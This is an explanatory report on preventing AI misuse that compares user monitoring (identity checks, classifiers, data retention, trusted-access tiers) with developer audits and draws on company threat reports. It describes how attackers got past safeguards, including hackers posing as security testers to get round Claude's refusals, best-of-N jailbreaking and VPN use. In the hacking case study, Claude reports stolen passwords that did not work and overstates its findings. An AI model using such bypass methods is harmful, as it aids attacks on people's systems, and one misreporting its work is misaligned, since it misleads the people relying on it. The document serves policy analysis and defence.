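# Preventing AI Misuse: Monitoring Users or Auditing Developers

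## What are the two strategies, and who is responsible for what?

AI misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. People have used AI systems to commit fraud, break into computers, make abusive images and plan violence, and governments fear that someone will use one to help build a weapon. Accidents are a separate problem, in which the system fails or acts harmfully on its own without any user intending the result. At least two parties are usually to blame for misuse, the person who asked for help and the company whose system provided it.

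Of the two main strategies, one focuses on users and the other on developers. Under user monitoring, a company identifies its users, records and analyses what they do, and restricts or bans those it judges dangerous. Under developer duties, the law requires the companies that build and supply AI to test their models and maintain safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. In a developer audit, someone outside the company's chain of command then checks whether its models, safeguards and procedures meet a stated standard.

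The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) treats auditing as one of several closely related kinds of outside assessment. Outside assessors may have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own staff and may notice different risks. The Center also warns that assessors still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to, and that it is hard to foresee how people will misuse a system in a particular setting.

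### The chain from developer to user

LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, lists seven groups of actors in the chain from chips to eventual harm: chip makers, cloud computing providers, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, the platforms where people buy goods or spread content, and end users. Most of the argument about misuse concerns three of these. A developer is a company that trains a model. A deployer offers a model to others inside its own product or service. An end user, or user, sends requests to the model.

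One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI is both developer and deployer because it trains the GPT models and runs ChatGPT. A bank that uses another company's model in its customer-service chat is only a deployer. If the bank trains the model further, it takes on part of the developer's role, according to *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency.

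The parties in the chain know different things. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model. The deployer knows what the product is for and often who its customers are, while only the user knows their own intentions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a developer that can document known biases in its training data but probably cannot predict how the risks will differ between a bank using the model in Frankfurt and one using it in London.

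How much a company can learn about a user also depends on where the model runs. Many people use a model through a company's servers, so every request passes through machines the company controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, and anyone can download them and run the model without the developer's involvement. The developer then has no requests to read or accounts to close. Some companies host open-weight models for paying customers and can monitor those users as any other deployer can, but someone who runs the model at home has no host to monitor them.

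### One request for help with a break-in

Suppose someone asks an AI coding assistant for help getting into a company's network. A small software firm sells the assistant and rents the underlying model from a large developer. The wording of the request does not show whether this is misuse, because a security tester working for the network's owner might type the same sentence as a thief. LawAI makes the same point about email, where the same ability produces both fraudulent messages and legitimate marketing.

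By the time the request arrives, the developer has already made most of its choices. It has trained the model to refuse some kinds of help. It may have tested how useful the model is to an attacker, and it has decided whether to release the model, to whom, and in what form. It may also have added filters, many of which are classifiers, programs that sort text or behaviour into categories, in this case "suspicious" and "not suspicious". An auditor can examine all of this, including whether the developer acted on its own test results.

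User monitoring begins at sign-up. A know-your-customer (KYC) check, a term from banking, establishes who a customer is and how much risk they pose, before or while the company serves them. If the company has verified that a customer does security testing for a living, it can offer trusted access, which gives verified users abilities that other users don't get. If it knows only an email address, it has to judge each request by its content and the account's history. Someone reviewing the logs a week later may see a pattern that no single request revealed, such as the same question asked about dozens of unrelated networks, and close the account.

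| Point of action | Strategy | What remains if the user has downloaded the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer duties | Refusals remain at first, but the user can train them away |
| Testing before release | Developer duties | The results can inform the release decision, but not later use |
| Filters | Either | The user can run the model without them |
| Release decision | Developer duties | This was the developer's last point of control |
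| Outside audit | Developer duties | An auditor can still check the work done before release |
| Sign-up and KYC | User monitoring | Nothing, unless a host runs the model |
| Log review | User monitoring | Nothing, unless a host keeps logs |
| Ban | User monitoring | Nothing, unless a host controls the account |

Filters fall under both strategies because a classifier that blocks the request can also add a mark to the user's record. The software firm between the developer and the user may hold the customer's name and payment details while the developer holds the more capable classifiers, so neither can judge the request well without the other. NTIA therefore recommended that developers tell deployers about intended uses and that deployers report back on actual effects.

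### Why the strategies compete

The two strategies compete first over who is to blame for misuse. In March 2026 the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* recommended that Congress bar states from penalising AI developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". Under that rule a state could prosecute the thief in the example but could not penalise the developer for the thief's crime. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, saw an opening for a liability shield like the one that protects gun manufacturers. An analysis in Lawfare pointed out that existing legal doctrines may expose developers to liability for what others do with their models, so such a shield might take away legal recourse that victims already have.

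Six months later, some senators were considering nearly the reverse. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a debate over a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

Economists and lawyers typically put liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm most cheaply. LawAI suggest that for intentional misuse this may be the end user, who chose to do harm. For material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, they suggest that liability across the whole production chain may be appropriate. The principle is less helpful for the break-in than it first appears, because although the thief could avoid the harm at no cost by not committing the crime, liability changes the thief's behaviour only if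 there is a real chance of getting caught. Where that chance is small, the question is which of the remaining parties can prevent the break-in most cheaply, and people disagree about that.

Each approach also burdens different people. A developer initially pays for audits and testing but typically passes the expense on to its customers. Monitoring also costs the company money, and users lose some privacy, including those who have done nothing wrong. If the law applies only after harm has occurred, the victim bears the loss first and then has to seek compensation.

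Lawmakers tend to place duties on developers. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting by developers of the most powerful models, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. A safety framework, also called a frontier AI framework, is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that these frameworks, and regulations with thresholds based on the computing power used in training, set out what developers must do as models become more capable but specify little about who may obtain those capabilities.

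The strategies still overlap a good deal, because the developer usually does the monitoring, at least when it also runs the product. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists "preventing and monitoring model misuse" among nine safety practices that a regulator might require of developers. An auditor assessing that practice will ask whether the company's identity checks work and whether anyone reads the alerts. Monitoring records can also show an auditor what the tests before release missed. But a company that must prove it prevents misuse has a strong reason to watch its users more closely, which weakens the case for developer duties as the more private option.

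### Four positions

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, wants governments to punish harmful use and largely leave model development alone. Its best reason is that punishing harmful use addresses the harm directly. *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime*, published by the firm, compares regulating development to an indirect bank shot in billiards, and argues that a government that wants less fraud should prosecute fraudsters rather than ask every toolmaker to assess whether someone might commit fraud with the tool. Audits also take money and time that start-ups lack and their larger rivals have. Writing for the firm in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Matt Perault (2025) cites computers as a precedent. No single law governs how companies build them, but a person who commits a crime with one is liable.

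The firm has an obvious financial interest, but its position is less absolute than the slogan. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* also proposes that developers of the more powerful base models make short factual disclosures, and suggests that a federal office could test models for dangerous national security capabilities. Finding the culprits is a harder problem. Many misusers are anonymous or live abroad, and prosecutors will often need a company's logs to identify even those they could prosecute, so punishing misuse depends on someone having monitored use.

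Others would regulate the deployers. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, told NTIA that regulators should focus on "operators", those who deploy algorithms, because they make the decisions that matter most for society. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute reaches a related conclusion from a more critical starting point. It argues that harm arises from the interaction of people, organisations and technology, so no test of a model alone can reveal it, and that deployers should assess and reduce the risks of particular uses with help from outside experts. This argument has some force in the break-in example, because the software firm is better placed than the developer to learn whether its customer tests security for a living. But a small deployer may have neither the staff nor the incentive to find out.

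The same essay contains a useful answer to Perault's comparison with computers. Car manufacturers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles, even when the law or a contract forbids it. Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI model is more like a computer or a car in this respect.

A broad coalition wants binding law and mandatory audits for developers. On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signers included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute. They asked that the government, not AI companies, set enforceable safety standards for advanced AI, that audits be mandatory and independent, and that states remain free to go further than Congress. Their best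 argument is that voluntary openness reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Schuett and colleagues make the academic case that developers understand the technology best but have incentives that do not match the public interest, so regulators and third parties should supervise them closely.

The letter is stronger as a statement of political support than as evidence about misuse. Its signers relied heavily on incidents in which AI models escaped human oversight, which is a different danger from a person using a model to do harm. They did not ask for identity checks or any other monitoring of users. Support for audits is also not limited to critics of AI companies. The day before the letter, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would require these audits.

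The non-profit group Fathom wants governments to license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check AI developers against a public standard. The best argument for this is that specialists would do the technical work while regulators set standards and review results, a point LawAI make about outside testing in general. California's legislature passed a bill on these lines, SB 813, at the end of August 2026, as its sponsor Fathom (2026) announced. The main limit is that the scheme is voluntary, as reported in Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*, so it may attract careful developers and miss careless ones. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors with accounting firms, but AI assessors do not yet have an equivalent of accountants'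 long-established standards.

These positions can be combined. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, recommends rules for the most capable models to complement rules on particular uses.

### Four tests

The most important test of either strategy is how much misuse it prevents, which is hard to measure. A company can count the accounts it has banned, and an auditor can count the faults it has found, but neither can tell from these counts how many break-ins or frauds would otherwise have happened.

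The next test is how much each strategy harms innocent people. One such harm is a false positive, where a company wrongly flags an innocent user or request as dangerous, as with the security tester who loses an account in the middle of a job. Other harms are lost privacy, higher prices and useful products that never reach the market, so both audits and monitoring harm innocent people.

Displacement is the movement of blocked misusers to another tool or supplier. If the thief in the example loses one account and finishes the job with an open-weight model, the ban has done little except delay the thief. Rules for developers can also cause displacement. LawAI warns that where new suppliers can easily enter a market, rules that bind only the established companies may push activity towards less scrupulous ones.

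The last test is enforceability, which depends on whether anyone can observe a breach, whether an agency has the authority, skill and budget to act on it, and whether the penalty would deter. An official can easily check whether a developer submitted a model for review, but it is much harder to tell whether the developer's daily practice matches its published promises, or whether the name on a user's account belongs to the person at the keyboard.

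## How do AI companies identify, watch and ban users?

An AI company usually knows little about a new user and only sometimes asks for proof of identity. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI follow roughly the same sequence, from collecting details at sign-up to a possible ban and appeal.

### Sign-up and identity checks

An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists the data the company collects from the start. Users supply their name, email address and phone number, and payment details if they buy a subscription. Their devices automatically send the device type, browser, identifiers and an IP address that gives a rough location. Location matters because using Anthropic's products from an unsupported region can lead to a ban.

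None of this proves who someone is, but it helps a company connect accounts. If someone has already used a phone number to verify one Claude account, Anthropic rejects that number for another account until support staff unlink it. This slows down a banned user who wants to return, though they can get around it with a second phone number. Anthropic also looks for signs that a user is under 18. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the company disables the accounts of suspected minors and reinstates users who pass an age check run by another company, Yoti.

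When Anthropic wants stronger proof of identity, it uses Persona, an identity-checking firm in San Francisco. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists three triggers for verification: a user tries to reach certain capabilities, the company runs a routine "platform integrity" check, or it has another safety or compliance reason. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, Anthropic spokesperson Thariq Shihipar said in June 2026 that the checks applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and that the checks gave those users a way to appeal. The published triggers would allow Anthropic to check many more people.

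The user needs a physical, unexpired government photo ID, such as a passport, driving licence or national identity card. Persona refuses photocopies, screenshots, digital licences, student cards and temporary paper IDs, and it may ask for a live selfie to compare with the document. Someone verifying an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Persona stores the images, which Anthropic can view on Persona's platform, for instance to decide an appeal, but doesn't copy. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them, though its help page doesn't specify the period. A user who fails can try again several times and then contact Anthropic.

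Anthropic added these checks to its privacy policy in a version that took effect on 8 July 2026 and covers only consumer accounts. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says only that the company may ask users to confirm their age or identity. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that the policy itself has a new category of "Verification Data", which includes the ID image and the details on it, a photo or video of the face, the result of the check, and a facial geometry template. The template is a set of measurements of the face, which some jurisdictions regulate as biometric data.

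Tanya Chib, a technology lawyer quoted by PPC Land, objected that Anthropic's policy describes verification as the user's choice but doesn't explain what happens to someone who declines. European law treats consent as valid only if refusing carries no penalty. If users who decline lose their accounts, Anthropic would have trouble relying on consent, although the policy also cites other legal grounds.

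OpenAI runs similar checks. It tells users in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it occasionally asks for a government ID and makes no exceptions. It also verifies some organisations that use its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model.

### From a suspicious request to a ban

Most monitoring starts with classifiers, which score each request or response for risk. OpenAI normally displays an answer as the model generates it, but if a user may be breaking the rules, it can hold the answer back until it passes further checks. This is the mildest measure, because an innocent user whose answer passes waits only a few extra seconds.

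A classifier that looks at one request at a time will miss some misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. The series is obviously an attack, even though each version may look like a harmless oddity. Espionage and extortion campaigns are even harder to spot because the work may be spread over many sessions and accounts. To find such patterns, the company has to store what people wrote and compare it later.

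How long Anthropic stores a conversation depends on the product and on whether a classifier has flagged the conversation. Anthropic publishes separate rules for consumers (*How long do you store my data?*), for businesses (*How long do you store my organization's data?*), and for its most capable models, Fable and Mythos (*Covered Models*).

| Record | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
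| Requests and responses through the API | 30 days, unless the customer has agreed other terms |
| Business use of Fable and Mythos | At least 30 days, with exceptions for some customers |
| Conversations flagged as violations | Up to 2 years |
| Classifier scores for flagged conversations | Up to 7 years |

The last two rows mean that Anthropic may keep a score for five years after deleting the conversation it was based on. During that time, nobody can check whether the classifier was right.

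People see only a small part of this material. When businesses use Fable or Mythos, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations by default. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't alter records each access. PPC Land reported that, for consumers, Anthropic separates flagged content from the user's ID but may reconnect the two to enforce its rules.

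Penalties usually increase in steps. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. For suspected hacking, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* instead describes a temporary suspension, and customers who want access back in less than seven days can appeal to the support team. OpenAI says there that it is still calibrating these systems and that they may sometimes flag legitimate security work.

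Anthropic can warn users or suspend or close their accounts, and banned users can appeal through a form. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for the first half of 2026. The bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions, so the total doesn't measure how much misuse the company stopped.

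### Trusted access for security work

Screening requests by content alone works badly when attackers and defenders need the same help, such as getting into a company's network. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that the leading models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. OpenAI addresses this through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which relaxes some safeguards for people and organisations it has vetted.

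OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) set out three levels of access, illustrated with a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. At the default level, which required no special vetting, GPT-5.5 refused to write code that exploited the flaw and offered to build a scanner for vulnerable versions instead. For a user approved for Trusted Access, the same model wrote working exploit code and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to run the exploit against a live address. At the third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber used the exploit to break into a test machine and retrieve information from it.

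OpenAI checked users more closely at each higher level of access. To get Trusted Access, defenders had to pass its vetting and show that they worked in authorised settings. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure, with stronger verification, tighter account controls and limits on approved uses. From 1 June, individuals using its most permissive models also had to turn on phishing-resistant login, while organisations could instead attest that their own sign-on system resisted phishing. This requirement makes sense because attackers have more reason to steal accounts with fewer safeguards.

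OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, and didn't expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. Even approved users of GPT-5.5 couldn't get help with stealing passwords, deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems.

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers under the name Daybreak, days after it delayed its Astra model because of the hacking abilities the model showed in testing, as Axios reported. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders for work such as finding flaws, analysing malware and checking repairs. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security, which approved organisations can use to test whether an attack works.

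Adults can apply for Blue as individuals. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required them to protect their accounts with a physical security key. An organisation first completes a "Know Your Business" check with Persona, the same firm that Anthropic uses. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, OpenAI then decides whether the organisation is eligible and suitable. Only organisations can apply for Red, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

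By late November 2026 OpenAI had extended the tiers to its GPT-6 models as follows.

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
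| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Blue therefore unlocks less on the newer models. A self-employed security tester can normally get only Blue, and so faces the same refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra as the public, while employees of a large company with Red do not.

Even after an organisation is approved, access stays off until an administrator enables it for particular staff or projects. To use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity risk, the organisation must also pass a check of its security setup, and its API requests must come from network addresses on an approved list.

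All this gives OpenAI good evidence of who the customer is, but much weaker evidence about the target. Verified testers may attack only systems they own or have permission to test, and OpenAI depends heavily on them to follow this rule. In the break-in example, Persona could confirm that the tester's firm exists, but not that the network's owner had hired it. OpenAI acknowledged in May that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users were targeting and whether they had authorisation.

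Anthropic's system is simpler than OpenAI's. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but Fable has added safeguards, particularly for hacking and biology. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is open only to approved partners. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described these partners as vetted organisations in trusted-access programmes for cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI's tiers distinguish more finely between users, but customers have to work out which combination of model, tier and setting applies to them.

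The division didn't satisfy the US government at first. InfoQ (2026) reported that three days after the first versions of Fable and Mythos reached Amazon's cloud service, Anthropic asked Amazon to withdraw both from all users, citing an export-control directive. The directive applied to Fable despite its additional safeguards.

### Institutions that vouch for biologists

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that a company may be unable to recognise a dangerous answer from an AI tool that designs proteins or predicts their structure, even when it can see the whole answer. The answer may be a sequence of letters standing for amino acids, and a filter would have to predict what the protein will do in a living body to judge whether the sequence is dangerous.

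Feldman and colleagues find each of the available methods inadequate. A user can get around a keyword filter. A homology search compares a new sequence with those of known pathogens, so it will miss a harmful design that resembles none of them. Functional annotation labels sequences by what they probably do, but the labels are incomplete, and nobody can yet reliably predict whether a new sequence will be toxic or cause disease. They therefore want the company hosting the tool to consider whether it can trust the user as well as whether the output looks dangerous.

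Their proposal is based on the system banks use against money laundering, which combines identity checks at the start with monitoring of later transactions. In the first of three tiers, a researcher applies through a university, hospital, company or government laboratory. The institution confirms who the researcher is and what the work is for, and it risks losing access if it vouches carelessly. The tool's host decides which institutions to trust and sets stricter conditions for more dangerous tools. The host also refuses anyone on government sanctions or terrorism lists and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. An independent researcher would need an institution to sponsor them.

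The second tier screens what the tool produces and compares it with the researcher's stated purpose. Someone developing a flu vaccine will generate sequences that resemble parts of the virus, so a reviewer would let the work continue. If someone who had said they were studying mitochondrial genomes generated the same sequences, that would prompt a closer review, and the host could freeze the output during the review. The third tier looks for patterns over weeks or months, such as repeated flags or use at odds with the declared project. A person, not a program, would have to decide on any suspension. Hosts would also share lists of excluded users, so that someone banned by one host couldn't move to another.

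The criticism of content filters is convincing, but it also weakens the proposal's second tier, which uses the same homology searches and annotations. A new and dangerous design could pass that screen without a flag. The third tier would then have less evidence too, because repeated flags are one of its main signals. Much of the protection would therefore depend on how carefully institutions vet their own researchers. Feldman and colleagues accept that a malicious insider who works slowly would be hard to detect, that a hostile state could set up a front institution, and that the scheme can't control tools people run on their own machines.

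They expect little inconvenience for legitimate researchers, since most already go through institutional approvals for laboratory work. That is plausible for a university biologist but less so for an amateur or a small start-up, and they offer no trial of the scheme as evidence. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a set of test questions for measuring when models refuse biological requests, similarly recommends reserving some content for verified scientists under institutional oversight. It notes that nobody has yet deployed such verification systematically for AI in biology, and lists practical obstacles including shared login details, faked credentials, uneven oversight between institutions and the difficulty of verifying intent as well as identity.

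### What passes to the deployer

When a deployer sells the product, the developer may never deal with the end user, so it uses contracts to make the deployer do some of the monitoring. Databricks, which hosts data and AI models for businesses, lists such terms in its *OpenAI high risk use case mitigation requirements*. A business that uses OpenAI's models through Databricks to build a chat product must keep conversations on the product's topic, so that customers can't use it as a general chatbot. If the product generates code, the business must either restrict that feature to its own staff or monitor it for misuse. The code must also be reviewed before use.

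The rules on identity are looser. If outsiders can use the product, the deployer has to either require two-factor login or log each user's ID or IP address. A deployer could therefore comply while knowing only a user's IP address, which would be of little use against a thief who hides it.

OpenAI also encourages deployers to attach a "safety identifier", a fixed code for each end user, to every request. It advises them to make the code by scrambling a username or email address, to hide the person's identity. OpenAI can then tell that one user sent fifty suspicious requests, but has to ask the deployer for the name. A person who uses two deployers' products may have two unrelated codes.

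Identifiers are optional, but a deployer that doesn't send them risks losing its own access when a customer misuses the model. In the break-in example, OpenAI may suspend the whole software firm because of one thief among its customers. If the firm sends identifiers, OpenAI can suspend only the thief, after a human review and warnings. For suspicious work in biology or chemistry, OpenAI may go further and block an identifier completely, and it says it has no way to unblock one. The deployer then has to stop the same person from opening a new account, because OpenAI would see only a new identifier.

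Daybreak's rules are stricter. An approved organisation normally can't pass its access on to customers. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports an exception for security companies in a separate partner programme, which may build the models into services for their clients.

Some contracts require "zero data retention", which means the developer deletes each request and response once it has processed them. Databricks promises users of some of its AI features that its model partners keep no data, "even for abuse monitoring". The developer can still screen each request as it arrives, but it can't search past requests for patterns.

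Anthropic tried to end zero data retention for its most capable models in June 2026, when it required every business using Fable or Mythos to accept 30 days of storage. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms objected that they couldn't let another company hold confidential records, and Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models, Willing reported. In September, Anthropic relented and let eligible customers use Fable without retention while it built a replacement.

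Both companies now want the customer to hold the records and automated systems to search them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a version called Private Safety Processing. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity and can decide whether to act, but its staff can't read the conversation. The customer investigates and may share evidence if it wants to appeal. However, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review.

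The replacement described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the customer more responsibility. Alerts go to the customer's security team, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. For a bank, this may even improve the review, because its staff know what their colleagues are supposed to be working on and have permission to see the files. It works less well if the customer ignores the alerts or if the people running the company are misusing the model.

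It may also make attacks that involve several customers harder to detect. An attacker with login details stolen from three companies would leave part of the evidence with each. Neither developer's announcement explains how its system would combine those parts.

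## How much misuse does monitoring users catch?

AI companies regularly catch serious misuse by monitoring their users, but nobody knows what share of it they catch. Most of the evidence comes from threat reports, in which the companies describe operations they have found and accounts they have closed. These cases are strong evidence that monitoring can find skilled, well-funded misusers, but in many of them some of the harm had already happened.

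The companies' totals are hard to compare because OpenAI counts networks and Anthropic counts accounts. One network may include many accounts, and one person may hold several. OpenAI broke up more than 40 malicious networks between February 2024, when it began publishing threat reports, and October 2025, according to the news site Parameter. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of those accounts used AI to write malware and similar tools, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

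A total is also a poor measure of harm. OpenAI observed in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that the scams and influence operations it had caught all used AI-generated content but had very different results. Looking at how far particular operations got before the company stopped them is more useful.

### The hacking campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming assistant, to break into other organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers pursued about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that they got into "a handful".

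The hackers chose the targets, and Claude searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the volume and speed of the requests, which peaked at several operations per second. People stepped in mainly to approve important steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, while the human operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing its findings and approving what to take.

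To get past Claude's trained refusals, the hackers posed as employees of legitimate security firms who were testing defences. Each request looked like routine technical work, which is the same difficulty as in the example of the thief and the security tester. However, the activity went on long enough to trigger detection.

By then the hackers had achieved their aims at some of the targets. They had taken data from at least one technology company, and Anthropic found signs that they had passed their access to other teams for longer-term spying. Closing the hackers' Claude accounts couldn't recover the data or remove any other teams from the victims' networks. The victims had to lock intruders out themselves, so it mattered that Anthropic also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

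Anthropic doesn't give a start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. After detecting it, the company spent ten days working out the campaign's extent and banned accounts as it identified them. Ten days may be quick for an investigation of this size, but it is slow compared with the attack. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness, exploit it and start exploring the victim's network.

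Monitoring also may not be the reason so few break-ins succeeded. Claude often exaggerated its results, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The hackers had to check all of its results, which must have slowed them down.

Anthropic improved its classifiers after the campaign and began work on earlier detection. Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals. Several of these attackers had made substantial progress before Anthropic stopped them. A group whose methods and targets pointed to Russian state espionage had copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters had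 taken more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider.

### The influence campaigns of 2026

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two covert influence campaigns, one from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian campaign "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines". AI did much less of the work in both than in the hacking campaign.

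The Russian operators appear to have controlled a supposed research institute in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented person called Mia Clark. They recruited local researchers who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, as Antoniuk reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, so the operators used VPNs, which hide a user's location.

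The operators of one influence campaign used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them use it to create material for the campaign, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They did produce some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. At least some of the false claims spread widely enough for fact-checkers and officials to respond.

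The operators of a Russian influence campaign that used ChatGPT claimed that in May 2026 they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold activities about Ukraine. The activities featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says that a Peruvian news outlet reported that one school had held such an event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested refusing entry to people who had professed support for Bandera. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 for impact, the first it had disrupted at that level.

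The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered articles under their names to small and medium-sized publications. Most of the articles were about the conflict between the United States and Iran. The operators used ChatGPT to polish them and to help write the pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, so the campaign had been publishing for about 15 months and was still active around the time OpenAI exposed it. These dates don't show when the operators started using ChatGPT. The operators also posted batches of social media comments, which few people seem to have noticed.

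Both campaigns had therefore reached real audiences before the bans, and both could continue without ChatGPT. The institute's local staff had apparently written much of its published research themselves. Public exposure may have hurt the campaigns more than losing the accounts did. Middle East Monitor, which had published at least 21 articles by four of the fake journalists, has since taken down their author pages. Another fake journalist's posts on the community pages of Daily Kos, a US political site, were still up when NPR reported the story.

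Outsiders could check parts of OpenAI's account because the articles and the news reports about the school event were public. They can check much less of Anthropic's account of the hacking campaign because Anthropic didn't name the victims. OpenAI also had to check the operators' claims, because the operators sometimes took credit in their reports for events they hadn't caused.

Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut and that it "helped get them caught". A more careful group could have written its progress reports without AI and left OpenAI much less to find.

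### Why nobody can calculate a detection rate

A detection rate is the number of misusers a company catches divided by the total number of misusers, but the company can't count the ones it misses. Suppose it catches 30 hacking groups in a year. Its detection rate is about 90 percent if 33 groups were using its models, but only 5 percent if there were 600. Trends are also hard to interpret, because a rise from 30 groups to 60 could mean more misuse or better detection.

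The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic wrote that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel ones. That selection makes sense for warning other defenders, but it is a poor basis for estimating how well monitoring usually works. Companies also have commercial and political reasons to publicise some cases, since a successful investigation makes them look responsible and may support a policy they favour. Each company can see only what people do with its own models.

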